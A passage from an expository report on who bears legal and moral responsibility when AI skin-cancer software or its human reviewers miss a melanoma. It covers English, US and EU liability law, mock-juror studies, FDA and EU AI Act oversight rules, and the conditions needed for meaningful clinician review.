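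Outsourced reading complicates this in England too, because some of DERM's second readers work with Skin Analytics rather than the hospital. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court decided that Barclays Bank was not vicariously liable for a self-employed doctor who had examined its job applicants. But the same court had held in Woodland, a 2013 case about a school swimming lesson, that some organisations remain responsible for care they hand to a contractor, and it named patients among the people this rule protects. The woman could therefore probably sue the hospital if an outside company's reader was negligent.

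The Woodland rule helps her much less after an autonomous discharge, because it requires the contractor to have been negligent, and software cannot be negligent in law. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. She would therefore need to find a person or organisation that had been careless. For example, the hospital might have let the AI assess a type of lesion that the manufacturer excludes, or ignored a run of earlier misses.

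If the hospital followed national guidance and the patient's cancer was among the 5% that software with 95% sensitivity is expected to miss, she might have no negligence claim against anyone. A second read by a dermatologist would have given her another chance of a correct diagnosis, and a court could also have examined the dermatologist's care.

The Taskforce is more optimistic about the law in general. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce considers English common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, with judges extending existing rules by analogy. Much of this remains prediction, and the Taskforce's statement does not bind the courts.

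### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

The best-known analysis of a doctor's choice is American. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered a doctor who receives a treatment recommendation from an AI. They varied whether the AI recommended standard care, whether it was right, and whether the doctor followed it. These are the four combinations in which the patient comes to harm:

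| AI recommended | AI was | Doctor | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Rejected the advice | Liable |
| Standard care | Wrong | Followed the advice | Not liable |
| Non-standard care | Right | Rejected the advice | Not liable |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Followed the advice | Liable |

In each row, the result depends on whether the doctor gave standard care, whatever the AI advised. A doctor is legally safe in rejecting unusual advice, even if it was good, but not in accepting unusual advice that was bad. The safest course for doctors is therefore to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. Radiology Business notes in its account of the article that this could limit how far AI improves care.

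Price and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec, expected that following AI advice to depart from standard care would become a legal defence well before courts held doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Six years later, Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that using AI as a "confirmatory tool" was still safest for now, but that jurors might come to see following its advice as reasonable.

The analysis is harder to apply to a mole, because standard care here means judging an image. A dermatologist who agrees with the AI and discharges the patient is not liable if a competent colleague would have done the same with the same images and history. Relying on the AI's benign label is a weak defence for anyone whose job was to check it.

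In the override, the dermatologist knew that the software had flagged melanoma. A patient's lawyer would argue that a careful doctor would then have arranged a biopsy, which carries little risk. The dermatologist could reply that most flags are false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 referrals, 2,820 of the 3,390 flagged patients (83%) had no cancer, and the dermatologist's job was to discharge most of them. If every override that missed a cancer counted as negligence, dermatologists would stop overriding the AI and clinics would fill with people without cancer. It would be fairer to judge whether this override was reasonable given what the image and history showed.

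### What mock jurors decided

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) tested whether jurors punish doctors for following unusual advice. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended standard or non-standard treatment and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The doctor's decision always harmed the patient, and participants judged how reasonable it had been.

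Participants were more lenient when the doctor had given standard care, as Price and colleagues would predict, and also when the doctor had accepted the AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were judged more leniently than those who rejected it, but when it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care brought no similar protection. Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability is less of a barrier to using AI than legal scholars had feared.

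That study concerned treatment, whereas a missed diagnosis raises the question of what the doctor should have seen. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) put this to 1,334 US adults, who read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, gives most of these results for the brain bleed, and Medicine@Brown (2025) gives the last one:

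| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About one-third |

For lung cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the abnormality, and 63.5% did when the AI had missed it too. This 15-point gap and the 23-point gap for the brain bleed are probably both real. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each group had about 133 people, and the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26 points for cancer and from 11 to 34 for the brain bleed.

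An override that goes wrong therefore looks worse to the public than an error the AI also made. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that radiologists could be worse off than if they had missed the finding without AI. One explanation is hindsight. Participants knew the bleed was real, so the AI's flag seemed to prove that a careful person would have found it. Learning that half of all flags are false alarms reminded them that the radiologist could not have known this one was genuine. A dermatologist sued over an override would want the court to hear the 83% figure for the same reason.

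Whether a radiologist examines the scan before seeing the AI's result also affects blame. In a follow-up study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, mock jurors considered the case of a patient with a suspected stroke. The radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault after a single read with AI, compared with 53% after a double read, in which the radiologist examined the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

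The patient's injury and the missed bleed were the same in both versions, so jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for the extra effort of a second read. There is little evidence that human-first reading improves accuracy, so a hospital could adopt double reads for legal protection without making patients any safer.

These experiments show how people react to a short story. They are a poor guide to verdicts because participants heard no expert witnesses and saw no patient. In England, a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury. The results may matter more to American insurers, who set settlement offers partly by guessing what a jury would do. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a commentary on Tobia and colleagues' experiment, adds that the prospect of liability influences which tools hospitals buy and developers build.

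### When the doctor and the AI both missed it

In the agreed discharge, the patient might claim that the AI misled the dermatologist. To win on that point, she must normally show that the dermatologist would more likely than not have reached the right answer otherwise. It is hard to decide whether "otherwise" means with no AI or with an AI that worked properly.

The experiments described earlier show how much this choice matters. The table covers cases in which both the AI and the clinician's final answer were wrong. It estimates how many of those clinicians would have been right without AI, and how many would have been right with correct AI advice. The last column assumes that clinicians who were wrong on their own would have accepted correct advice at the rate seen in the rest of the study, and that those who were right on their own would have stayed right.

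| Study | Both wrong | Clinician right without AI | Clinician right with correct AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, text questions | 61 | 17 (28%) | About 74% |
| Guo, lung pathology | 94 | 12 (13%) | About 65% |
| Küper, skin lesions | 625 | 82 (13%) | About 22% |

If the comparison is with no AI, a patient relying only on these averages would lose her case on the figures from all three studies, because most of the clinicians would have made the mistake anyway. If the comparison is with a working AI, she would win on the figures from two of them but lose on Küper's, where dermatologists ignored most of the advice they received. A manufacturer could then defend itself by arguing that doctors take little notice of its product.

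The right comparison depends on what the defendant did wrong. A patient who says the software was defective would compare it with software that worked, while one who says the hospital should never have shown the dermatologist an unproven AI would compare using the AI with using no AI. Courts also look for evidence about the individual doctor and do not decide a claim from averages alone. If the dermatologist recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's label, that record could decide the case.

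If the doctor and the manufacturer are both legally responsible for the same injury, a patient can recover the full amount from either under English law, and the defendants then divide the cost between them. Some American states instead limit each defendant's liability to its own share, so if one cannot pay, the patient loses that share.

### Did the delay cause the harm?

Even a patient who proves a negligent miss must show what difference the delay made, because some melanomas have already spread by the first appointment. If she later dies of the disease, group statistics give a rough answer:

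chance that the delay caused the death = (risk of death with the delay − risk without it) / risk of death with the delay

Suppose a delayed diagnosis raised a patient's risk of dying of melanoma from 10% to 35%, and she died. The probability that the delay caused her death is 25 divided by 35, or 71%, so it more likely than not did. If the melanoma was already dangerous and the delay raised her risk from 40% to 55%, the probability is only 15 divided by 55, or 27%. The delay still harmed her, but her family would probably fail to prove that it caused her death.

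English law does not compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a GP wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was a lymphoma, and the delay cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis. A patient can still claim for extra treatment that an earlier diagnosis would have avoided, such as lymph node surgery.

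Many American states compensate for a lost chance of survival. Under the method Massachusetts adopted in 2008, if a missed melanoma diagnosis reduced a patient's chance of survival by 15 percentage points, the award would be 15% of the full damages for the death, or $150,000 if those damages were $1 million. In England, the same error could result in no damages for the death itself.

### Suing the manufacturer

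A patient claiming under product liability has to show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. This could give her a claim when software discharges her without a clinician's review, if the law counts the software as a product.

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 may often not cover diagnostic software. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) says this definition excludes many modern systems. Software built into a physical device is easier to bring within the Act than a program that a hospital uses over the internet. The patient could still sue the manufacturer for negligent design, but she would then have to prove carelessness.

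American product liability law differs from state to state, and courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. A manufacturer can also argue that it had to warn only the doctor, who then decided how to treat the patient. That defence makes little sense when software discharges a patient on its own, since no doctor made the decision. Federal law also blocks many state claims over devices approved through the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding process, though most medical AI has reached the market by other routes.

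The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

Suppose a clinic in Munich uses skin software that first went on sale in 2027. A patient whose melanoma it missed would first give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court could then order the software company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for that version or the reasons for its melanoma threshold. If the company refused, the court would presume that the software was defective.

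She might still struggle to prove her case after receiving the documents. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the software was probably defective, or that a defect probably caused her injury. The court must then presume the rest. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The company owes her no less if a dermatologist should have caught the mistake, and no contract can take away her claim. She has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and who is liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury is slow to emerge, which could matter for cancer.

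The directive gives her no claim in the case where the dermatologist overrode the software, because the software was right and the dermatologist's reading was a service rather than a product. She would have to rely on German negligence law instead.

### Is a missed melanoma a defect?

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer would argue that nobody can expect a test to catch every cancer, since dermatologists miss melanomas too. If it honestly states that its software has 95% sensitivity, it has disclosed that the software will miss about one melanoma in 20.

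The patient has two good replies. First, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a sentence about sensitivity in the instructions is not a complete defence. Second, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The directive gives the example of a smoke alarm, which has a similar purpose to software that checks for cancer. But a missed melanoma is less clearly a product failure than a smoke alarm that doesn't sound during a fire, because an early melanoma may look exactly like a harmless mole.

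A single miss will therefore rarely be enough to prove the software defective. The patient would have a stronger claim if the company's records showed that this version missed more cancers than advertised, or did badly on her skin type. A court can treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts apply this to software, where every copy of a version is identical, one successful claim could support those of many other patients.

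Software on sale before the deadline stays under the old rules unless an update makes a "substantial modification", which turns it into a new product. EU or national safety rules determine which updates qualify. Where those rules set no threshold, an update qualifies if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment and also changes or increases the risk. For example, raising the melanoma threshold so that the software clears more patients might qualify.

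### Countries that are not ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. It found that 12 countries had started and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

That count leaves out Germany, which published its new Act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order evidence from third parties, such as suppliers and the authorities that monitor products. The Irish government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no draft law five days before the deadline. Patients generally cannot sue a private company directly under a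 directive, so those in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older national law until the new law is in place.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped patients prove negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and presume a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against hospitals and doctors therefore still depend on each country's rules.

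Some countries reduce the need to sue by compensating patients through a public body. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) mentions such bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France, which pay claims and then try to recover the money from manufacturers. This suits cases where AI discharges a patient without human review well, because the patient does not have to work out whose mistake it was.

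Great Britain may follow the EU in reforming product liability law. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission's *Product liability* proposed treating software and AI as products and extending the time limit to 25 years for injuries that take long to appear. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, a manufacturer in a case that is exceptionally hard to prove could either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or take on the burden of disproving it. In a £200,000 claim, a company would usually contest the defect if it thought it had a better than even chance of disproving it, and would otherwise offer about £100,000. The Law Commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027, so the patients in the South East rollout do not yet have these protections.

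### Manufacturers that accept liability

Some makers of autonomous systems voluntarily accept responsibility for them. The American company Digital Diagnostics makes LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist's review. In 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the Food and Drug Administration. The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that the creator of such a system should be liable for its diagnoses, and the company has taken out medical malpractice insurance. In 2019, the American Medical Association also adopted the position that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it.

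This makes sense because the primary care doctor who orders the test usually can't grade the photograph or check the system's answer. But the promise applies only when staff use the system as instructed, and only to the disease it is authorised to detect. A patient whose glaucoma went unnoticed would have no claim under it, because the system does not look for glaucoma. Insurance also doesn't prove that anyone was at fault for a particular miss. In its main trial, the system caught 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy, so missing about one in eight such patients is part of its normal performance.

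Skin Analytics takes the opposite approach, and its instructions disclaim responsibility for how hospitals use DERM. Under English law, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. Skin Analytics' contract with a hospital can decide which of them ultimately pays, but the patient can still sue either.

Who pays the claims for missed cancers could affect whether the second read continues. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 20 missed cancers leads to a successful claim for £200,000. The 30 misses in 10,000 referrals would then cost £300,000. A second read that found 18 of the 30 would save about £180,000 in claims and cost about £112,000 in readers' fees. A manufacturer would therefore have a financial reason to fund the second read if it paid the claims, but not if it had passed liability to the hospital. The hospital would still have to pay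 to assess the thousands of patients whom the readers recalled.

### When the reader is in another country

Remote reading lets a hospital send images to a dermatologist who works under different rules. In the United States, a doctor normally needs a licence in the state where the patient is. A dermatologist in Ohio who reads images from Texas without a Texas licence could face discipline there, and their malpractice insurance might not cover a claim. Many states have joined a compact that makes it quicker to get licences in several states.

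In the EU, by contrast, a 2011 directive on cross-border healthcare treats telemedicine as taking place where the provider is established. A dermatologist in Spain who reads images of a patient in Germany therefore works under Spanish professional rules, and the patient would normally complain to the Spanish authorities. In Britain, the General Medical Council can discipline only doctors on its register. If a hospital used an unregistered reader abroad, the patient would have no British regulator to hear a complaint about that doctor. She could still sue the hospital, which is usually easier than enforcing a judgment overseas. If the AI discharged her without human review, there would be no reader whose licence a regulator could remove, but the regulator could investigate the doctors who set up the service.

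When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the new EU directive lets patients sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A patient in Munich could therefore bring a claim over software made in London without suing in England. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive under the UK's post-Brexit agreement with the EU, though Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September 2026. Once the directive applies there, a patient in Belfast whose melanoma was missed will be able to treat a cloud-based AI as a defective product, while a patient in Birmingham may still have to prove that somebody was careless.

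## What must a doctor be able to do for oversight to be real?

To oversee an AI system, a doctor must be able to notice its mistakes and act on them. A remote dermatologist needs evidence beyond the AI's label, time to study it, the skill to judge it, freedom to disagree with the AI, and information about what happened to earlier patients. European and American rules cover parts of this list, but none sets a minimum time per case. A hospital can put a doctor's name on a discharge without giving that doctor a realistic chance to prevent a mistake.

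### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include medical AI that an outside body must assess before sale, which covers most diagnostic software. Suppose a hospital in Munich uses such software to sort photographs of moles. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rule on human oversight. The manufacturer must supply the software in a way that enables the dermatologist overseeing it to:

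- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

For software like DERM, correct interpretation includes knowing that "melanoma" may be the worst plausible diagnosis instead of the likeliest.

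The duty to make doctors aware of automation bias is weaker than it looks, because a dermatologist can know about the bias and still give in to it. In the trial described earlier, flawed chatbot advice misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should require only awareness when software design and working conditions also cause the bias. They also criticise the Act for dividing responsibility unevenly between the manufacturer and the hospital.

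Article 14 does not require a doctor to check every case. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, it does normally require two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for diagnosis, so a hospital could probably let software discharge patients on its own if trained staff monitored it and could stop it.

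The hospital also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the software and, if the software appears to present a risk, suspend it and alert the manufacturer and the authorities. It must also keep the software's automatic logs for a period suited to their purpose, of at least six months. Six months would be too short for skin cancer, because patients in the English follow-up described earlier who came back with the same lesion did so after 16 months on average.

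### The duties start in 2028, if they survive

The Munich dermatologist cannot rely on these rules yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed the start of the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The hospital's duties begin on the same day, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period that may cover software already on the market by then, so some hospitals may go on using older products outside the new rules.

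Device makers had lobbied for an exemption, arguing that they already had to comply with the EU's medical device law. The European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act with few direct duties. *Medical AI at Risk*, by the campaign group Health Action International, warned that medical AI would then keep its high-risk label but lose the safeguards that come with it. The final law kept the duties, but the European Commission can now limit a particular duty where device law already gives patients equivalent protection.

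The Omnibus also relaxed a broader duty to train staff. Organisations using AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding. The separate requirement for competent and trained overseers remains.

A second reform could still remove much of this. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). Taylor Wessing expects the proposal to make device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, in favour of removing overlapping requirements. The committee's members also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării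 și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament expects to vote in mid-December and would then negotiate with national governments. Article 14 in its present form may therefore never apply to skin software.

### The American test

In the United States, the doctor's ability to check software helps to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it at all. A 2016 law exempted some software that advises health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

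1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads a diagnosis of kidney failure in a patient's record and lists the treatments in a named guideline can pass only if it shows the doctor which facts about the patient matched which parts of the guideline, and whether any expected information was missing.

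Software that analyses a photograph of a mole fails the first condition because the FDA counts dermatology pictures as medical images. The agency's examples of regulated devices include software that uses an image of a lesion to assess whether it is malignant. Software that analyses an image is a device even if its output is a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid regulation by adding a heat map or a written explanation.

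The idea behind this division is sensible. A doctor can follow the reasoning in a guideline but not in the millions of weights of a neural network. When the doctor can't check the software's reasoning, the agency can ask the manufacturer for evidence that the software works.

The fourth condition still depends on what the manufacturer intends and provides, and doctors may not use the information well. In the CORA experiment, physicians often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when a cited passage seemed to support the wrong answer.

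The FDA takes automation bias into account. It distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The second is the danger when the AI has cleared a mole. The FDA also considers the fourth condition unmet when a decision is urgent, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice. A long queue can leave the doctor just as short of time, but the guidance covers the manufacturer's intended use of the software, not a hospital's staffing.

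The 2026 version is more permissive than the 2022 version. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, manufacturers can describe their method in less detail, and the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Neither change loosens the rules for software that reads images.

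Conversational systems such as AMIE raise a different problem, because they can advise patients directly. The current guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI. Its discussion paper sorts them by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI and complete its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

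### DermaSensor and the doctor in the room

Once software counts as a device, the FDA can define the doctor's role through the use it authorises. In January 2024, it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld instrument for doctors who are not dermatologists. The doctor places the tip on a lesion, the instrument shines light into the skin, and an algorithm analyses how the light scatters. The screen then shows "Monitor", or "Investigate Further" with a score from 1 to 10.

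The authorisation covers patients aged 40 and over, and only lesions the doctor already finds suspicious. The result helps the doctor decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. The doctor must combine it with their own examination and everything else they know about the patient, and must not base a diagnosis on it alone or use it to confirm cancer.

The doctor's own judgement still matters because the device misses some cancers. Its main trial included 1,579 lesions, 224 of them cancers. The device flagged 95.5% of the cancers but cleared only 20.7% of the harmless lesions. By these figures, it cleared about 290 lesions with a "Monitor" result, and 10 of those, about one in 29, were cancers. A doctor who was already worried about a lesion therefore has good reason to stay worried after a "Monitor" result.

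In a companion study, 108 primary care physicians assessed cases with and without the device's result. With it, the share of cancers they would have referred rose from 82.0% to 91.4%, which cut the number missed by about half. However, the share of patients with harmless lesions whom they correctly chose not to refer fell from 44.2% to 32.4%. Even with the device's result, the physicians missed more cancers than the device did in the main trial, so they probably overrode some correct warnings, although the mix of cases differed between the two studies.

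Unlike a remote reviewer, these doctors can touch the lesion, examine the rest of the skin and question the patient. But many have little training in recognising skin cancer, so telling them to use their own judgement may protect patients less than it appears to. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) also note in *Man, Machine, or Both?* that the FDA warned of limited data on sensitivity in people with darker skin and advised caution.

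### What regulators tell doctors

Professional bodies put most of the responsibility on the individual doctor. The General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the UK, tells them they remain responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Its *Good medical practice* (2024) also requires them to work within their competence and to raise concerns if inadequate equipment or systems put patients at risk. A dermatologist with too little time for a second read therefore has a duty to report it.

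The 2024 guidance on AI from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors in the United States, holds physicians responsible for how they respond to an AI's recommendation. A physician who departs from the recommendation should record why. One who follows it should be able to give a clinical reason, so citing the software's benign result would not be enough.

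The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, divides responsibility differently. Since 2019, its policy has been that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. That is likely to be the manufacturer when the system's threshold clears too many melanomas, and it is the hospital when the queue leaves a reader one minute per mole.

Partridge (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, reports interviews with 30 people who assess or photograph possible melanomas, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. The interviewees thought that AI could help inexperienced colleagues most, but that only experienced clinicians could reliably recognise its errors. Experienced clinicians often preferred to decide first and then use the AI to check their work. In a second read, the dermatologist checks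 the AI instead.

### Can responsibility go missing?

The best-known argument that a machine can cause harm for which nobody is responsible is in the philosopher Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. Neither the makers nor the operators of a machine that learns from experience can predict everything it will do. Blaming them for harm that nobody could foresee or prevent would be unjust. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

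When applied to a missed melanoma, the argument leaves out what people do know about the software's failures. Skin cancer software normally stays the same between updates, so its manufacturer can measure how often it fails, even if nobody can predict which mole it will get wrong. A hospital that adopts software with 95% sensitivity knows that the software will miss about one cancer in 20. The hospital can take responsibility for accepting that risk, as it does when it buys any other imperfect test.

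Doctors also rely on many things they cannot fully inspect. Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. A GP can't examine the chemistry inside a laboratory analyser, but is still responsible for ordering the right test and for questioning a result that doesn't fit the patient. On this view, a dermatologist needs good evidence of when the AI is reliable more than an explanation of how it works.

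This reply works well for the decision to use AI, but less well for the second read. The laboratory catches the analyser's errors by testing the machine against samples with known values, so the GP would be at fault only for ignoring an obvious conflict with the patient's symptoms. A second reader's whole job, however, is to find the AI's mistakes. To hold the reader responsible for missing one, a hospital needs to show that the reader could have found it, and the software's good overall record does not establish that.

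### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

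One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information. Another is the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing because of automation.

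A second reader can end up in a similar position. The AI removes the obvious cancers from the queue, and the few that remain are easy to miss. If the dermatologist misses one, the record shows their name beside the final decision, while the choices of threshold, camera and workload are harder to see.

However, Elish's argument concerns blame that falls on the wrong person, and some reviewers deserve the blame. A dermatologist who approves 60 discharges without opening the photographs has failed at a task within their control. A named reviewer also gives the patient someone to ask for an explanation. The best response to a crumple zone is therefore to give the reviewer more control, or to move the blame to whoever withheld that control, rather than to remove the reviewer's name.

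Tom Lawton and colleagues raise a similar concern about legal liability in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). In the usual design, the AI makes a recommendation and the clinician approves or rejects it. Lawton and colleagues argue that this reduces the clinician to a "sense check" while leaving them legally accountable for advice whose origins they do not understand or control. The design also leaves less room for what clinicians do best, such as discussing a patient's preferences. If the patient is harmed, the clinician may suffer lasting distress over a mistake that began with the software.

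The financial part of this argument is weaker for an NHS doctor, whose hospital trust normally pays, than for an American doctor who works as an independent contractor. But in both countries the doctor can face a complaint, an investigation by a regulator and the guilt of having approved the discharge, and a hospital's insurance cannot protect the doctor from these.

### Does human review excuse poor software?

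Ben Green objects to policies that rely on human oversight. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies from various countries and found two problems. People generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. The promise of oversight also makes officials more comfortable adopting a faulty algorithm and lets both the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it. Specialists in the AI Act have voiced similar concerns, and one complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

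Second readers in English skin services found some cancers that the AI had cleared, so a check can be worth having even if it is far from perfect. Reviewers who can question the patient, as in virtual urgent care, may also learn something the AI did not.

Green would keep people involved in decisions, but proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

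A hospital could apply this to a second read by asking whether the service would be acceptable with readers performing as measured. In the earlier example of 10,000 referrals, a second read raised the share of cancers caught from 95% to 98%. If readers caught only 22% of the AI's misses, as the lung pathologists did, the share would reach about 96%. A hospital that would accept the software only if readers caught nearly everything should not buy it.

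### Five conditions for fair responsibility

Matthias's two requirements, knowledge and control, are a good starting point for deciding when a reviewer should answer for a missed cancer. To stop the AI's error from reaching the patient, four things have to happen in turn. The evidence must reveal the cancer, and the reviewer must examine it properly, recognise the danger and act:

chance of catching the error = revealed × examined × recognised × acted on

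Each term is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. With invented values of 90%, 90%, 80% and 90%, the reviewer catches 58% of the AI's errors. If pressure to keep patients out of clinic halves the last value, the reviewer catches only 29%, despite being just as skilled. If the photograph doesn't show the cancer, the reviewer catches none of these errors.

Each step depends on a condition that someone other than the reviewer can often control. A fifth condition, feedback, affects whether the reviewer gets better or worse over time.

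| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The reviewer sees only what misled the AI | Hospital and manufacturer |
| Time | The reviewer glances at the case and accepts the label | Hospital or reading company |
| Competence | The reviewer looks carefully but does not recognise the cancer | Reviewer and employer |
| Authority to override without penalty | The reviewer has doubts but lets the discharge stand | Hospital or reading company |
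| Feedback on outcomes | The reviewer repeats mistakes without knowing it | Hospital and manufacturer |

The reviewer should be responsible for what they did under the conditions they had. Whoever failed to provide a condition needed for real oversight should be responsible for the errors this caused. This is a moral standard, and a court may divide liability differently.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, reaches several of the same requirements from a study of bone marrow diagnosis. Gitau recommends software that shows its confidence and makes disagreement easy, audits that reveal patterns of error, and a commitment by hospitals to maintain pathologists' skills. Gitau also recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm each AI recommendation before it enters the medical record. However, a hurried clinician can click to confirm without looking at the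 image. A sentence about what the clinician saw in the image would be better evidence of review, but would take longer to write.

### A queue of cleared moles

Suppose a remote dermatologist has a three-hour session to review 60 moles that the AI has labelled benign. If one in 220 of these moles is cancerous, as in the earlier example, only about one session in four will include a cancer.

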